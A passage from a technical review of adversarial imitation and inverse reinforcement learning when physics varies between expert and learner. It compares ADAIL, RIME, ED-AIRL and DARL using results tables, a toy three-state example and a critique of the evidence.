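After training, the policy uses the separate network's estimates instead of the true parameters, so it can adjust if the physics changes during a run. For cases where nobody knows which parameters vary, a variant replaces the parameters with a code learned without labels. One network compresses each transition into the code, and another learns to predict the next state from the current state, the action and the code. Lu and Tompson tried this variant on Half Cheetah with only friction varying, as a proof of concept.

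The parameter-predicting head targets the physics term directly. Let $z$ be the output of the shared layers. If $z$ contains no information about the learner's physics, then $P(\text{source}\mid z) = p_0$ and the physics term is zero, leaving only a comparison of expert and learner under the source dynamics. Even perfect gradient reversal therefore adds no evidence about the expert, so any improvement in the reward has to come from limiting which features it can use. If the head fails to predict the parameters, it may simply be too weak, with the information still available to the discriminator.

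In the three-state world, gradient reversal changes nothing at the first update. A random learner's individual state-action pairs don't reveal which physics applies, so the head can't predict it, and R keeps its misleading value of 0.69. The effect of later updates depends on the learner.

Suppose the learner goes right in both worlds, as the reward encourages. It then reaches C only under the source physics and B only under the swapped physics, so the head can predict the physics from the final state. Gradient reversal pushes the features to merge B and C, which erases the only distinction that matters for the task. If the learner has already found the correct behaviour, it reaches C in both worlds by different actions. Gradient reversal then merges L and R and keeps the states distinct, as a state-only reward would. The pressure towards invariance can therefore reinforce whatever the learner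 is already doing.

### What ADAIL achieved within its range

Lu and Tompson tested four simulated tasks. CartPole is a cart that has to balance a pole, and Hopper is a one-legged robot.

| Task | What varied | Range | Source value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | force applied by each action | −1 to 1 | 1 |
| Hopper | horizontal gravity; friction | −1 to 1; 1.5 to 2.5 | 0; 2 |
| Half Cheetah | horizontal gravity; friction | −3 to 3; 0 to 2 | 0; 0.5 |
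| Ant | horizontal gravity; friction | −5 to 5; 0 to 4 | 0; 1 |

Horizontal gravity acts roughly like a slope. With ordinary vertical gravity, the most extreme values tested correspond to slopes of about 6 degrees for Hopper, 17 for Half Cheetah and 27 for the ant, so the Hopper test is by far the mildest.

A negative force in CartPole reverses the effect of each action, so CartPole is the closest of the four tasks to the swapped world. GAIL with dynamics randomization failed whenever the force was reversed, while ADAIL did as well with reversed forces as with the original ones. ADAIL's policy failed across the range when it received random parameter values instead of estimates.

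This striking result is stronger evidence about the policy than about the reward. A policy that doesn't know the direction of the force cannot choose the correct action in both cases, however good its reward is. CartPole episodes also normally end when the pole falls, so a reward that is never negative, such as $-\log(1-D)$, tends to favour keeping the pole up. An informed policy could therefore learn to balance under a reversed force even with a poor discriminator.

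Lu and Tompson report the separate effect of gradient reversal only on Hopper. When they added it to GAIL with dynamics randomization, the average score rose from 2,160 ± 612 to 2,454 ± 431, a gain of 14%. They state neither the number of training runs nor what the ± measures. If it is the standard deviation between runs, each version would need about 26 runs for the gap to reach two standard errors, and with five runs the gap would be less than one. If it is the spread across physics settings, the smaller ± with gradient reversal would suggest more even performance, but each average could still come from a single training run. The gain could reflect a real benefit or chance.

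The Half Cheetah heat maps show the average score over ten episodes for each combination of gravity and friction. GAIL with randomization handled some changes in physics but fell short of the expert even in the source environment, which is consistent with the learner's other settings having distorted the reward. ADAIL matched the expert there, kept working across the range, and scored even higher where gravity helped, around a friction of 1.2 and a horizontal gravity of 2. An agent trained on the true reward, with the true parameters as an input, gave an approximate upper limit and performed similarly in all the environments.

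Lu and Tompson also report favourable results for Hopper and the ant, though they plotted the ant's scores on a logarithmic scale, which makes large gaps look small. ADAIL differs from randomized GAIL in both its discriminator and policy inputs, so we can't tell from these comparisons which change helped. As a separate test of extrapolation, Lu and Tompson held out a block of Half Cheetah settings from training. They evaluated only policies trained alongside the discriminator and did not freeze the reward to train a new policy on it, so the experiments don't show whether gradient reversal makes the reward itself more transferable.

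### When the expert's actions no longer work

Removing the physics term would still leave the behaviour term, and the expert's behaviour may be wrong for the new physics. Lu and Tompson raise this objection to randomization in imitation learning, arguing that a large change in physics can reverse the direction of an action's effect, so that the demonstrated actions no longer solve the task. The reversed force in CartPole is an example.

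Comparing only states avoids the problem if the learner can still reach the expert's states by other actions, but sometimes it can't. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, points out that if a robot's torque limits or friction differ from those of the human it copies, there may be no action that produces the human's next state. A discriminator on state transitions then penalizes the learner for a mismatch it cannot avoid.

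Kang, Liu and colleagues (2021) show the effect in a maze in *Off-Dynamics Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Hetero-Domain*. The demonstrations went round a short wall, and the learner trained in a maze with a longer one. Applying AIRL directly produced a reward that was highest at the corner, and the agent lingered there without finishing the task. The experiment used one fixed mismatch, not randomization, but averaging over several wall lengths would still leave demonstrations for only the short wall. To account for the mismatch, Kang and colleagues correct the discriminator's score with the ratio of transition likelihoods under the two dynamics.

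The survey describes more cautious methods that score how feasible each demonstration is for the learner, so the learner need not copy impossible ones. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) proposes detecting when the dynamics have changed too much for reliable execution and then abstaining. Its guarantees require no assumptions about the size of the change. Abstaining protects the robot but does not correct the reward.

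Recent experiments confirm that a mismatch between expert and learner hurts some methods much more than others. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) changed the learner's limb lengths and joint ranges but not the expert's, and cloned policies consistently performed poorly. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) used demonstrations from a Half Cheetah with a torso half the normal length. It reports that matching expert and learner in a learned space of compressed states beat several earlier methods and was robust to the mismatch. Both experiments kept the difference between expert and learner fixed, so neither shows how randomizing the learner's physics affects the discriminator.

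### The cost of invariance

*ADAIL* explicitly assumes that features of good behaviour and features that identify the physics are only loosely coupled. This assumption fails in the three-state world and can fail in ordinary robotics. For example, a slipping foot reveals low friction, but slipping is also a fault that a walking robot should avoid, and the reward can't discourage slipping if its features don't represent it.

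Research on classifiers that have to work in two domains puts a number on part of the cost. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves that if the features $Z$ have the same distribution in both domains but the labels $Y$ do not, the two error rates must satisfy

$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 \ge \tfrac12\, d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_1, Y_2)^2$$

where $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. In one of the paper's examples, a transformation aligns two groups of numbers perfectly but leaves their labels reversed, so any classifier that is right about one group is wrong about the other. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that pursue such invariance fundamentally flawed when the label distributions differ.

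Randomizing only the learner's physics creates a large difference of this kind, because all the expert data come from one physics. If the learner spends half its episodes in each of two settings, two thirds of the pooled data from the source physics are expert data, compared with none from the swapped physics. If the features had to look the same under both physics, the two error rates would add up to at least 0.23.

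The theorem in this form does not apply to ADAIL, because ADAIL trains its parameter-predicting head only on the learner's data. Those data all have the same label, so invariance among them doesn't conflict with recognizing the expert. This is a good design choice, and adding expert data to the head's training would lose its benefit. Some of the classification errors in the bound are also desirable, because gradient reversal should remove accuracy that comes from recognizing the physics.

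Training longer may not help. In the 2019 paper's digit-recognition experiments, accuracy in the new domain peaked within ten iterations and then declined, while accuracy in the original domain kept rising. A designer who can test only under the source physics would miss such a decline.

Other methods restrict the discriminator without requiring that its features carry no information about the physics. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that discriminators trained on images accidentally linked irrelevant visual features to the expert label. They constrained the discriminator's training so that it could not exploit such features, and the resulting method outperformed GAIL on robotic manipulation tasks. Another option is to choose the discriminator's inputs by hand, as the earlier robot-skills work did with its ten body measurements.

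*ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest recent reason to be wary of removing physical information. Its discriminator for a walking humanoid is deliberately given momentum, foot contact forces and contact timing over a short time window. The reference data are a fixed set of trajectories that an optimizer computed for a simplified one-body model of the robot, while the learner trains under domain randomization. The policy also receives a hand-written task reward.

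In simulation, the robot withstood pushes 16.7% stronger, at an 80% success rate, than one trained with the motion-based discriminator of Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), and it recovered in about half the time. Features that reveal the physics can therefore contain information the task needs. Lee and colleagues divide the contact forces by the robot's weight, which removes one obvious trace of mass but keeps information about how the feet push against the ground. Their experiment measured recovery from pushes and did not compare discriminators that hide the randomized parameters with ones that don't. The discriminator's output was also only one part of the reward.

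## What happens if the demonstrations come from several physics settings too?

If only the learner's physics are randomized, the discriminator can distinguish expert from learner by their physics, because all the expert data come from one setting. Using demonstrations from several settings removes that shortcut. If expert and learner face the same settings in the same proportions, a learner that matches the expert in every setting produces the same data, and the discriminator can do no better than chance. The new demonstrations also provide evidence about the reward that randomizing the learner cannot. But experts act differently under different physics, so it is less clear what a single learner should match.

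### Matching pooled data

GAIL copies an expert by matching occupancy measures. Under one physics this is enough, because each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. The reason is the flow equation, which counts the discounted visits to each state-action pair:

$$\rho(s,a) = \pi(a|s)\Big[\mu_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} T(s|s',a')\,\rho(s',a')\Big]$$

An agent is in state $s$ either because the episode starts there, with probability $\mu_0(s)$, or because an earlier action led there. Each state-action pair has one equation and one unknown, so there are $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ of each.

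Chae, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, consider a policy that divides its time evenly among $N$ settings. Its pooled occupancy measure is the average of the $N$ separate ones, and averaging the flow equations gives

$$\bar\rho(s,a) = \pi(a|s)\Big[\mu_0(s) + \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{s',a'} T_i(s|s',a')\,\rho_i(s',a')\Big]$$

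Each $\rho_i$ has its own transition function, so the terms on the right don't combine into $\bar\rho$. There are still $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ equations, but now $N|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ unknowns. Chae and colleagues conclude that matching the pooled measure is not guaranteed to recover the policy.

The count is a weaker argument than it seems, because each setting also has its own flow equation. With these included, there are $N|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ equations, enough to determine every $\rho_i$ for a given policy. If the same policy acts in all the settings, dividing its pooled measure at $(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives exactly $\pi(a|s)$.

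The real trouble is that the experts follow different policies. Write $\mu^E_j(s)$ for how often expert $j$ visits state $s$. Dividing the experts' pooled measure in the same way gives

$$\frac{\sum_j \mu^E_j(s)\,\pi^E_j(a|s)}{\sum_j \mu^E_j(s)}$$

Pooling the demonstrations gives a blend of the experts, weighted by how often each visits the state, and this blend may suit none of the settings. In the three-state world, the experts for the source and swapped physics blend into a 50/50 choice between actions. As the earlier example showed, a learner can't match their pooled data without knowing which physics applies. Even with that knowledge, it can match the data and still be wrong in each setting, like the walker that swapped its speeds on ice and rubber.

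### How RIME keeps the settings apart

Chae and colleagues call their method RIME, for robust imitation learning with multiple perturbed environments. A separate expert demonstrates in each of $N$ settings, and one policy, which does not receive the parameters, trains in all of them. The starting objective compares action probabilities directly, in the states that the learner visits:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^N \lambda_j(s)\, \mathcal D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\, \pi^E_j(\cdot|s)\big)\Big]$$

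$\mathcal D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance, and the weights $\lambda_j(s)$ sum to one in each state. The experts' policies are unknown because only recordings of the experts' behavior exist, and getting from this objective to an algorithm takes several steps.

1. **A discriminator for each pair.** Chae and colleagues prove that the objective is equivalent to training a discriminator $D_{ij}$ for every pair of a learner setting $i$ and an expert setting $j$, including pairs where the two differ. Two settings need four discriminators.
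2. **An importance ratio of 1.** The proof requires expert $j$'s actions in the states that the learner visits, but the recordings contain only the expert's own states. Cloning each expert and querying the clone was unstable. In a trial with one setting and ten random seeds, the learner mostly either matched the expert or failed completely. Chae and colleagues therefore use the expert's own states, which would call for weighting each one by the ratio of the learner's visits to the expert's. They set this ratio to 1, since estimating it gave almost the same results on most tasks.
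3. **The worst expert at each step.** To avoid choosing the weights $\lambda_j$, they replace the weighted sum with its largest term. For every action the learner takes in setting $i$, the reward is the lowest that any of the $N$ discriminators gives, $\min_j\,[-\log(1-D_{ij}(s,a))]$. An action earns a high reward only if it resembles the behaviour of every expert.
4. **Shared weights.** The $N$ discriminators for one learner setting can share all their layers except the last, which has one output per expert. This cuts the number of networks from $N^2$ to $N$.

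The policy then learns from these rewards, and the loop repeats. A gradient penalty stabilizes training by keeping the discriminators' output from changing too steeply.

With the correct ratio, the best $D_{ij}$ depends only on how likely the learner and the expert are to choose the action. Setting the ratio to 1 makes it $\rho^E_j/(\rho^E_j + \rho^\pi_i)$, which also depends on how often each of them visits the state. In practice, RIME therefore goes back to comparing occupancy measures, one pair at a time, and the physics can affect the score whenever $i$ and $j$ differ. RIME is distinctive in choosing the worst expert at each step. A comparison method called OMME uses the same discriminators but averages over all the learner's data from a setting before it picks the worst expert.

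### Results between the sampled settings

Chae and colleagues used four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Hopper, Half Cheetah, Ant and Walker2d. In the main experiment, experts demonstrated at 50% and 150% of normal gravity, with 50 recordings of 1,000 steps each. They then tested the trained policies at 21 gravity values from 50% to 150%. The table gives the mean return over these values, then the lowest. The pooled version of GAIL uses one discriminator for all the data, while the per-setting version uses one for each setting, so it compares learner and expert under the same gravity.

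| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Half Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIME | 2,887 / 2,332 | 4,577 / 4,261 | 4,269 / 3,712 | 4,402 / 3,910 |
| OMME | 2,020 / 1,354 | 4,467 / 3,869 | 3,854 / 3,353 | 3,788 / 2,715 |
| Pooled GAIL | 1,798 / 959 | 3,287 / 1,257 | 3,688 / 2,998 | 3,614 / 2,857 |
| Per-setting GAIL | 1,616 / 845 | 3,210 / 1,289 | 3,572 / 2,673 | 3,314 / 2,317 |

RIME led on every robot, and its advantage was largest at the worst gravity values. Sharing weights made little difference (2,858 / 2,333 on Hopper). The poor results of per-setting GAIL are surprising, because comparing learner and expert under the same gravity removes the physics shortcut. One possible explanation, which no experiment tested, is that 19 of the 21 test values never occurred in training. Per-setting discriminators accept a gait that suits either training value, whereas RIME penalizes actions typical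 of only one expert, which may favour gaits that also work between those values.

The Hopper experts scored 3,717 and 3,620 in their own settings, so RIME reached a little under 80% of their scores. On the ant, RIME beat both experts, who scored 3,619 and 4,183. The ant experts were evidently not optimal, so a high return is an imperfect sign of close imitation.

Adding a third expert at normal gravity helped the simpler methods most. Pooled GAIL's lowest score on Hopper rose from 959 to 2,290, almost matching RIME's 2,315. On Walker2d with varied mass, pooled GAIL's mean of 4,824 exceeded RIME's 4,753, though its lowest score was worse than RIME's. Pooled GAIL remained far behind on Walker2d with varied gravity, where its lowest score was 2,543 and RIME's was 4,821.

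When gravity and mass varied together, Chae and colleagues collected demonstrations only at the four corners of the range, with each parameter at 50% or 150%. They tested the policies on a grid of 36 combinations. On Hopper, RIME scored 3,043 / 2,431, compared with 1,636 / 712 for pooled GAIL. They conjecture that demonstrations at the corners would also be enough with more parameters.

Chae and colleagues also ran the two-setting test with recordings of states only, which contained most of what the learner needed for every robot except the ant. RIME scored 2,759 / 2,318 on Hopper with varied gravity, close to its result with actions. Its mean on Walker2d fell from 4,577 with actions to 3,768 without them. Every method failed to learn on the ant, which they attribute to its large state space of 111 numbers per step.

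In another test, the demonstrations came from three physics settings, but the learner trained only under normal physics. Its policy coped poorly when the physics changed, even though the learner had data from experts who could handle the changes.

All these scores measure how well a policy performs. Chae and colleagues did not freeze the discriminators and train a new policy on them, and it is unclear how anyone would, because each of RIME's $N^2$ scoring functions is tied to the setting in which the learner acted, and a new target setting has none. The experiments show that two-sided data can train one policy for a range of physics, but not that the data yield a transferable reward.

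### Learning a reward from chosen settings

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with the AIRL-ME score, in which all settings share a reward term and each has its own shaping term. They focus mainly on choosing the settings. In each round, their method keeps a set of plausible rewards and looks for the environment where acting on the current best guess would lose the most reward, averaged over that set. The expert then demonstrates there.

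For example, suppose the recordings don't show whether a goal lies behind the left or the right door. A maze where the agent has time for only one door has a high expected loss, because either choice is wrong under one of the plausible rewards. If both doors are blocked, no policy does better than another, so the expected loss is zero. The rule therefore avoids mazes that nobody can solve, which Kleine Buening and colleagues regard as uninformative. But Villin and colleagues found that an expert's aimless wandering in such a maze can be worth recording.

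The first test used small mazes with three goals and some lava to avoid. The learner could move obstacles, and watched two demonstrations in each of three mazes. When the learner chose the mazes, it located all three goals and most of the lava. With one fixed maze, it could find only the nearest goal, where the expert always went. Random obstacles did no better in a variant where they never blocked the expert's way out. After eight random mazes, the learner still hadn't found every goal, because the expert's best route kept leading to the same one.

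ED-AIRL is the adversarial version. It has no proper probability distribution over rewards, so it builds a substitute:

1. Run ordinary AIRL separately on the demonstrations from each environment visited so far, which gives one reward per environment.
2. Run AIRL-ME on all the demonstrations together, which gives the current best guess.
3. In each candidate environment, train a policy on the best guess, and measure how far it falls short of the best policy for each of the separate rewards.
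4. Request the next demonstrations in the environment where the total shortfall is largest.

Step 1 relies on the single-setting rewards that the method is meant to improve on. Disagreement between them is a rough measure of uncertainty, and it can miss errors they share.

For the robot experiments, Kleine Buening and colleagues changed gravity and body features to create 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 different ones for testing. They also used a continuous maze where walls moved and the agent had to collect three targets in any order. Every method received 50 recordings. These came from five environments (ten for the maze) for ED-AIRL and for DR-AIRL, which draws its environments at random, and from a single environment for AIRL and GAIL. For the AIRL methods, they froze the learned reward, trained a new policy on it in each test environment, and scored that policy on the true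 reward. The table shows scores with standard errors, where 100 is the expert's level and 0 is a random policy's.

| Method | Continuous maze | Hopper | Half Cheetah | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED-AIRL | 71 ± 2 | 52 ± 4 | 35 ± 13 | 69 ± 12 | −86 ± 5 |
| DR-AIRL | 53 ± 12 | 56 ± 4 | 40 ± 11 | 53 ± 5 | −95 ± 3 |
| AIRL | 52 ± 7 | 34 ± 4 | 16 ± 7 | 44 ± 8 | −97 ± 5 |
| RIME | −52 ± 3 | 53 ± 2 | −11 ± 9 | −4 ± 1 | −45 ± 8 |
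| GAIL | 17 ± 1 | 34 ± 1 | −6 ± 1 | 110 ± 1 | 75 ± 3 |

Demonstrations from several settings generally produced a better reward than the same number from one setting. The difference was clearest on Hopper, where DR-AIRL scored 56 and AIRL 34. The evidence for choosing environments rather than drawing them at random is weaker. ED-AIRL was ahead of DR-AIRL by 18 points in the maze and 16 on Swimmer, but slightly behind on Hopper and Half Cheetah. None of these gaps exceeds one and a half standard errors. In the 20 environments available for demonstrations, its lead was larger, 80 to 45 on Swimmer, but that is still only about two standard errors.

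On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, copying worked better than any learned reward, so the changes in physics posed little difficulty there. On the ant, all three AIRL methods did far worse than a random policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the simulator's default ant, on which AIRL was already known to fail, and it still failed with extra settings. RIME did well only on Hopper. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest this is because their environments differ from one another more than those in RIME's original tests.

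In the maze, AIRL's reward favoured the order in which the expert had collected the targets, first right, then middle, then left. If a wall blocked the right target, the reward penalized the agent for collecting the others. The extra settings corrected this, so ED-AIRL's reward did not favour one order. Giving AIRL more recordings from the same maze barely helped, while ED-AIRL improved up to about 25 recordings and then levelled off at around 65% of the expert's score.

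Villin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on ED-AIRL, compared RIME with learned rewards in small random worlds, where exact calculation avoids the instability of adversarial training. They gave each method 100 demonstrations from ten sets of dynamics, then measured its worst result over 1,000 new sets. The table gives the shortfall from the best achievable return, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Training dynamics all about equally different | Training dynamics unevenly different |
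|---|---|---|
| Reward, settings chosen by information gain | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Reward, settings chosen by Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Reward, cycling through the settings | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward, one setting only | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| RIME | 4.9 | 24.5 |

The first row is the version of their method without a warm-up. Several settings reduced the shortfall by more than 80% when the training dynamics were about equally different, and the choice among them mattered only when the differences were uneven. The comparison with RIME is not entirely even, because the learned reward is used to train a new policy in each new world, while RIME uses one policy in all of them. Being able to retrain is the benefit of having a reward, but it requires access to the target world or a simulator of it for training.

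### The price of more experts

If the results of Kleine Buening and colleagues hold up, two-sided randomization needs more set-ups but no more recordings in total. When Chae and colleagues cut the recordings from 50 per expert to five, RIME's mean return changed by at most 7% in seven of the eight combinations of robot and parameter. In the eighth, Hopper with varied gravity, it fell by 20%.

Limiting the number of settings is harder. Covering every combination of the parameters' minimum and maximum values takes $2^d$ experts for $d$ parameters. GenMimic varied six kinds of parameter for its humanoid, which would mean 64 experts, or 320 recordings at five each. Drawing settings at random avoids this growth but can waste the expert's time. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that randomization suits ordinary reinforcement learning because simulated episodes are much easier to collect than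 human demonstrations.

Choosing the settings takes extra computation. The number of times ED-AIRL trains a policy grows with the square of the number of rounds, and five rounds took between half a day and a day on one machine. Villin and colleagues reuse policies already trained during reward learning, so their selection step needs no additional ones. They also give a version that picks the whole sequence of settings before the expert starts, though with a looser guarantee. This would suit a lab that has to book an operator in advance. Their error bound depends on the total number of recordings, even with large batches from each setting, so a lab that finds it slow to change the physics can record many demonstrations in each setting.

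The experts in all these experiments were simulated agents, and collecting demonstrations from people raises other difficulties. An operator can push a heavier box or work on a slicker table, but no ordinary lab can reproduce the half of normal gravity that RIME's experts needed. People also need time to adapt to each change. Villin and colleagues show that if an expert's errors amount to pursuing a slightly wrong reward in every setting, the learned reward loses roughly as much as the expert does, and more demonstrations cannot remove that loss. This result does not cover someone who has adapted to some settings and not to others.

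Using a different person for each setting is also risky, because the rank and angle conditions for identifying a reward assume that all the experts share the same reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can relax the assumption that each expert is perfectly optimal, but if the operator on the slippery floor prefers to be more cautious than the one on the dry floor, the method will attribute that difference in preference to friction.

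## What does randomization add to a state-only reward?

A state-only reward can be learned from demonstrations in one physics setting, while two-sided randomization requires expert demonstrations in several. The extra demonstrations are worth collecting only if they lead to a better reward. AIRL-ME combines the two approaches by learning a state-only reward from several settings.

### Four designs in the three-state world

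The three-state world is small enough to work out what each design learns. Two experts both value C at 1. One cares about nothing else, and the other also incurs an energy penalty of 1.2 for R. The settings are the source physics and the swapped physics. The table shows how often an entropy-regularized agent reaches C when it is retrained with each learned reward, now frozen, in the swapped physics, where L leads to C.

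| Reward used for retraining | Expert with no penalty | Expert who pays for R |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 71% | 89% |
| State-only, no randomization | 71% | 43% |
| State-action, learner-side randomization | undetermined | undetermined |
| State-action, two-sided randomization | 71% | 89% |
| State-only, two-sided randomization | 71% | 66% |

For the expert with no penalty, the state-only reward is already correct, so randomization adds nothing. For the expert penalized for R, the source recordings imply that the reward for C is 0.33 lower than for B, while the swapped recordings imply that it is 2.33 higher, so no state-only reward fits both. With equal numbers of recordings from each world, the maximum-likelihood reward is 0.73 higher for C than for B. This ranks the two states correctly, but the agent then reaches C 66% of the time in both worlds, while the expert reaches it 43% of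 the time in one and 89% in the other.

The experimenter can tell from the poor fit that the expert cares about something other than the state, which they could not tell from the source recordings alone.

Learner-side randomization leaves the state-only results at 71% and 43%, provided the policy knows which physics applies. A state-action reward is still undetermined, because the demonstrations still give only one equation for two unknowns. The calculation favours two-sided randomization in one respect, because the target was one of the training settings.

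The same comparison in general terms is:

| Design | True rewards it can recover | Demonstrations | Dynamics covered | Main way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-only, no randomization | Rewards of the state, if the physics links the states | One setting | Any, on the same states | An action cost becomes a false preference between states |
| State-action, learner-side | None with certainty | One setting | Only the source | The reward favours the source actions or familiar physics |
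| State-action, two-sided | Rewards of state and action, if the settings pass the rank test | Several known, clearly different settings | Any, on the same states | The settings are too alike, or the experts' preferences differ |
| State-only, two-sided | Rewards of the state, sometimes even if no single setting is enough | Several settings | Any, on the same states | The reward is a compromise if the expert cares about actions |

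"Recover" here means up to a constant, and the coverage column assumes that recovery is exact.

### The case for randomizing

Besides identifying action penalties, demonstrations under several settings can help if the true reward depends only on the state.

For example, the source recordings are consistent with a reward of −5 in B and −4 in C, which misleads an agent that can end the episode at once by choosing L. Demonstrations in a world where L ends the episode resolve this ambiguity. The expert's action odds there depend on how C compares with stopping, so the reward in C must be 1, and the reward in B must then be 0 to match the source recordings.

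Randomizing the physics can also help when transitions are random. Suppose one action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, and another always leads to a state worth 5. The expert is indifferent between them, so a reward that is equal in all three states fits just as well. If a second physics raises the probability of the good outcome to 0.8, the first action is worth 3 more on average, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the expert chooses it 94% of the time. The expert's choices under the two physics together determine all three values up to a constant. Randomizing the physics does not remove AIRL's own difficulty with random transitions.

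Physics can also affect a state-only reward by changing which states the expert visits, as with Gui and Doshi's ants. Telling whether the expert prefers its leg posture or merely ends up in it takes recordings of more than one ant. Two ants with different disabled legs are enough if their leg postures differ and their torsos move the same way.

### The case against

All these gains come from new demonstrations, which randomizing only the learner's physics does not provide. A state-only input also does not fully remove the physics shortcut, because a slipping foot is still visible in the state.

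The necessary demonstrations may also be impractical to collect. Lu and Tompson designed *ADAIL* for cases where collecting them in several controlled environments is infeasible. Luo and colleagues think it is too strong to assume that an experimenter can change the physics and ask the expert for new data. If the true reward depends only on the state and one physics setting links all the states, using several settings can at most make the reward estimate more precise.

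### How DARL hides the next state

Luo and colleagues' alternative, dynamics-agnostic discriminator-ensemble reward learning (DARL), learns a reward that depends on state and action from demonstrations in one physics setting, without randomizing the learner's physics. A discriminator of states and actions can represent a shaping term only by predicting the next state, so DARL is meant to remove whatever makes that prediction possible.

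Two separate encoders turn the state and the action into codes, and the discriminator receives only the combined code $z$. (A single encoder for both could work out the transition internally.) Another network, $q$, learns to predict the next state $s'$ from $z$. DARL then penalizes an upper bound on the mutual information between $z$ and $s'$, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

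$$\hat I = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real pairs}}\big[\log q(s'|z)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled pairs}}\big[\log q(s'|z)\big]$$

The first average pairs each code with the next state that followed, and the second pairs it with a next state from elsewhere in the data. If $q$ scores equally well on both, the code doesn't help it predict. The discriminator and encoders minimize the usual classification loss plus $\eta\hat I$, where $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The bound is valid only if $q$ predicts well enough, so with a weak network $\hat I$ can be small while much of the information remains.

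In the three-state world, the encoder can lower the penalty by giving L and R the same code, since the choice between them determines the next state. B and C can keep different codes without raising the penalty because the episode ends after both. The result is a state-only reward, which still works after the swap. But sharing a code removes the energy penalty on R as well as the shaping, so DARL would make the same mistake as AIRL for the expert whose reward includes that energy penalty. On a robot, shaping and energy penalties may be easier to separate. The direction of a motor command affects where a joint goes, while an energy penalty depends only on the command's size, so an encoder could in principle keep the size and discard the direction.

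The penalty cannot fall to zero without making the reward useless. Simulators advance in small steps, so the next state resembles the current one, and a code with no information about the next state would contain almost none about the current state either. Luo and colleagues found the results sensitive to $\eta$ and used different values for different robots: 0.0003 for Hopper and Walker2d, 0.01 for Half Cheetah and 1 for Ant. A lab that cannot test in the target physics has no obvious way to choose $\eta$.

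DARL also adds no evidence about the expert. Among the many rewards that fit the source recordings, it favors those that carry little information about the next state, which can be the wrong choice.

### A reward tied to the policies it was trained against

Luo and colleagues tested their claim that a discriminator forgets the unskilled policies from early in its training. They ran GAIL on Half Cheetah and saved the discriminator every five rounds. They also trained a separate policy on the true reward and saved its data as it improved from unskilled to skilled. They then scored all of these data with each saved discriminator.

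The early discriminators were good at classifying low-return behaviour as non-expert, but the late ones gave low-return data more reward than high-return data. The late discriminators would therefore mislead a new policy from the start.

Randomizing the physics does not fix this. By the end of training, the learner is competent in most settings, so the discriminator has not been trained on clumsy behaviour under any friction or mass for many rounds. A wide randomization range may keep some falls in the data because the policy still fails at the extremes, but a trained policy that falls on ice behaves differently from a new one that moves at random.

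DARL's remedy is to save a copy of the discriminator and its encoders every five rounds and average the rewards of all the copies:

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{(D,E)\in\mathcal C} -\log\big(1 - D(E(s,a))\big)$$

Here $\mathcal C$ is the set of saved discriminator copies and $E$ combines the two encoders. Training ran for 500 rounds, which gives about 100 copies. The early copies can guide a clumsy policy, and the late ones can guide a skilled policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues average over the last ten rounds of AIRL-ME, which smooths out instability but would not restore the early discriminators.

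The two parts of DARL, the average and the information penalty, address different failures. A GAIL reward, which has neither part, could not train a policy to the expert's level even under the original physics. On Half Cheetah, the average without the information penalty trained a policy under normal gravity but failed completely once gravity changed.

### DARL's transfer tests

The experts provided eight recordings per robot under normal gravity. Luo and colleagues froze each learned reward and trained new policies on it under randomized gravity. Each episode used one of 20 values drawn from between 5.3 and 18 metres per second squared, roughly 0.5 to 1.8 times normal gravity.

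Reward consistency was measured as the share of policy updates after which the learned return and the true return moved in the same direction. A reward unrelated to the true one should score about 0.5. GAIL with a buffer trains its discriminator on learner data from the whole run, and VAIL limits how much information from the discriminator's input reaches its later layers.

| Method | Ant | Half Cheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
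|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARL | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| GAIL | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| GAIL with buffer | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| VAIL | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

In the learning curves, policies trained on DARL's reward did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, while the other methods' rewards did not produce good policies. Poor imitation did not cause these failures, since the policies trained alongside the discriminators reached at least 85% of the expert's return under normal gravity, except for state-only AIRL on Walker2d, which reached 66%.

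The consistency scores are weaker evidence than they look. Each score comes from policies that the method's own reward produced. When a reward trains a policy successfully, both returns tend to rise together, so the scores partly repeat the result of the learning curves. They also count a tiny change the same as a large one. The AIRL baseline may have been at a disadvantage because its reward term was a network with three hidden layers and it kept about ten rounds of earlier learner data, whereas Fu and colleagues used a linear reward term and kept 20 rounds.

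When Luo and colleagues also changed the damping of every joint, DARL remained robust on three robots. But on the ant, DARL's return fell far below that of a GAIL policy used without retraining. They suggest that the ant's larger state and action spaces make it harder to find a code that contains no information about the dynamics.

### What legged-robot labs do

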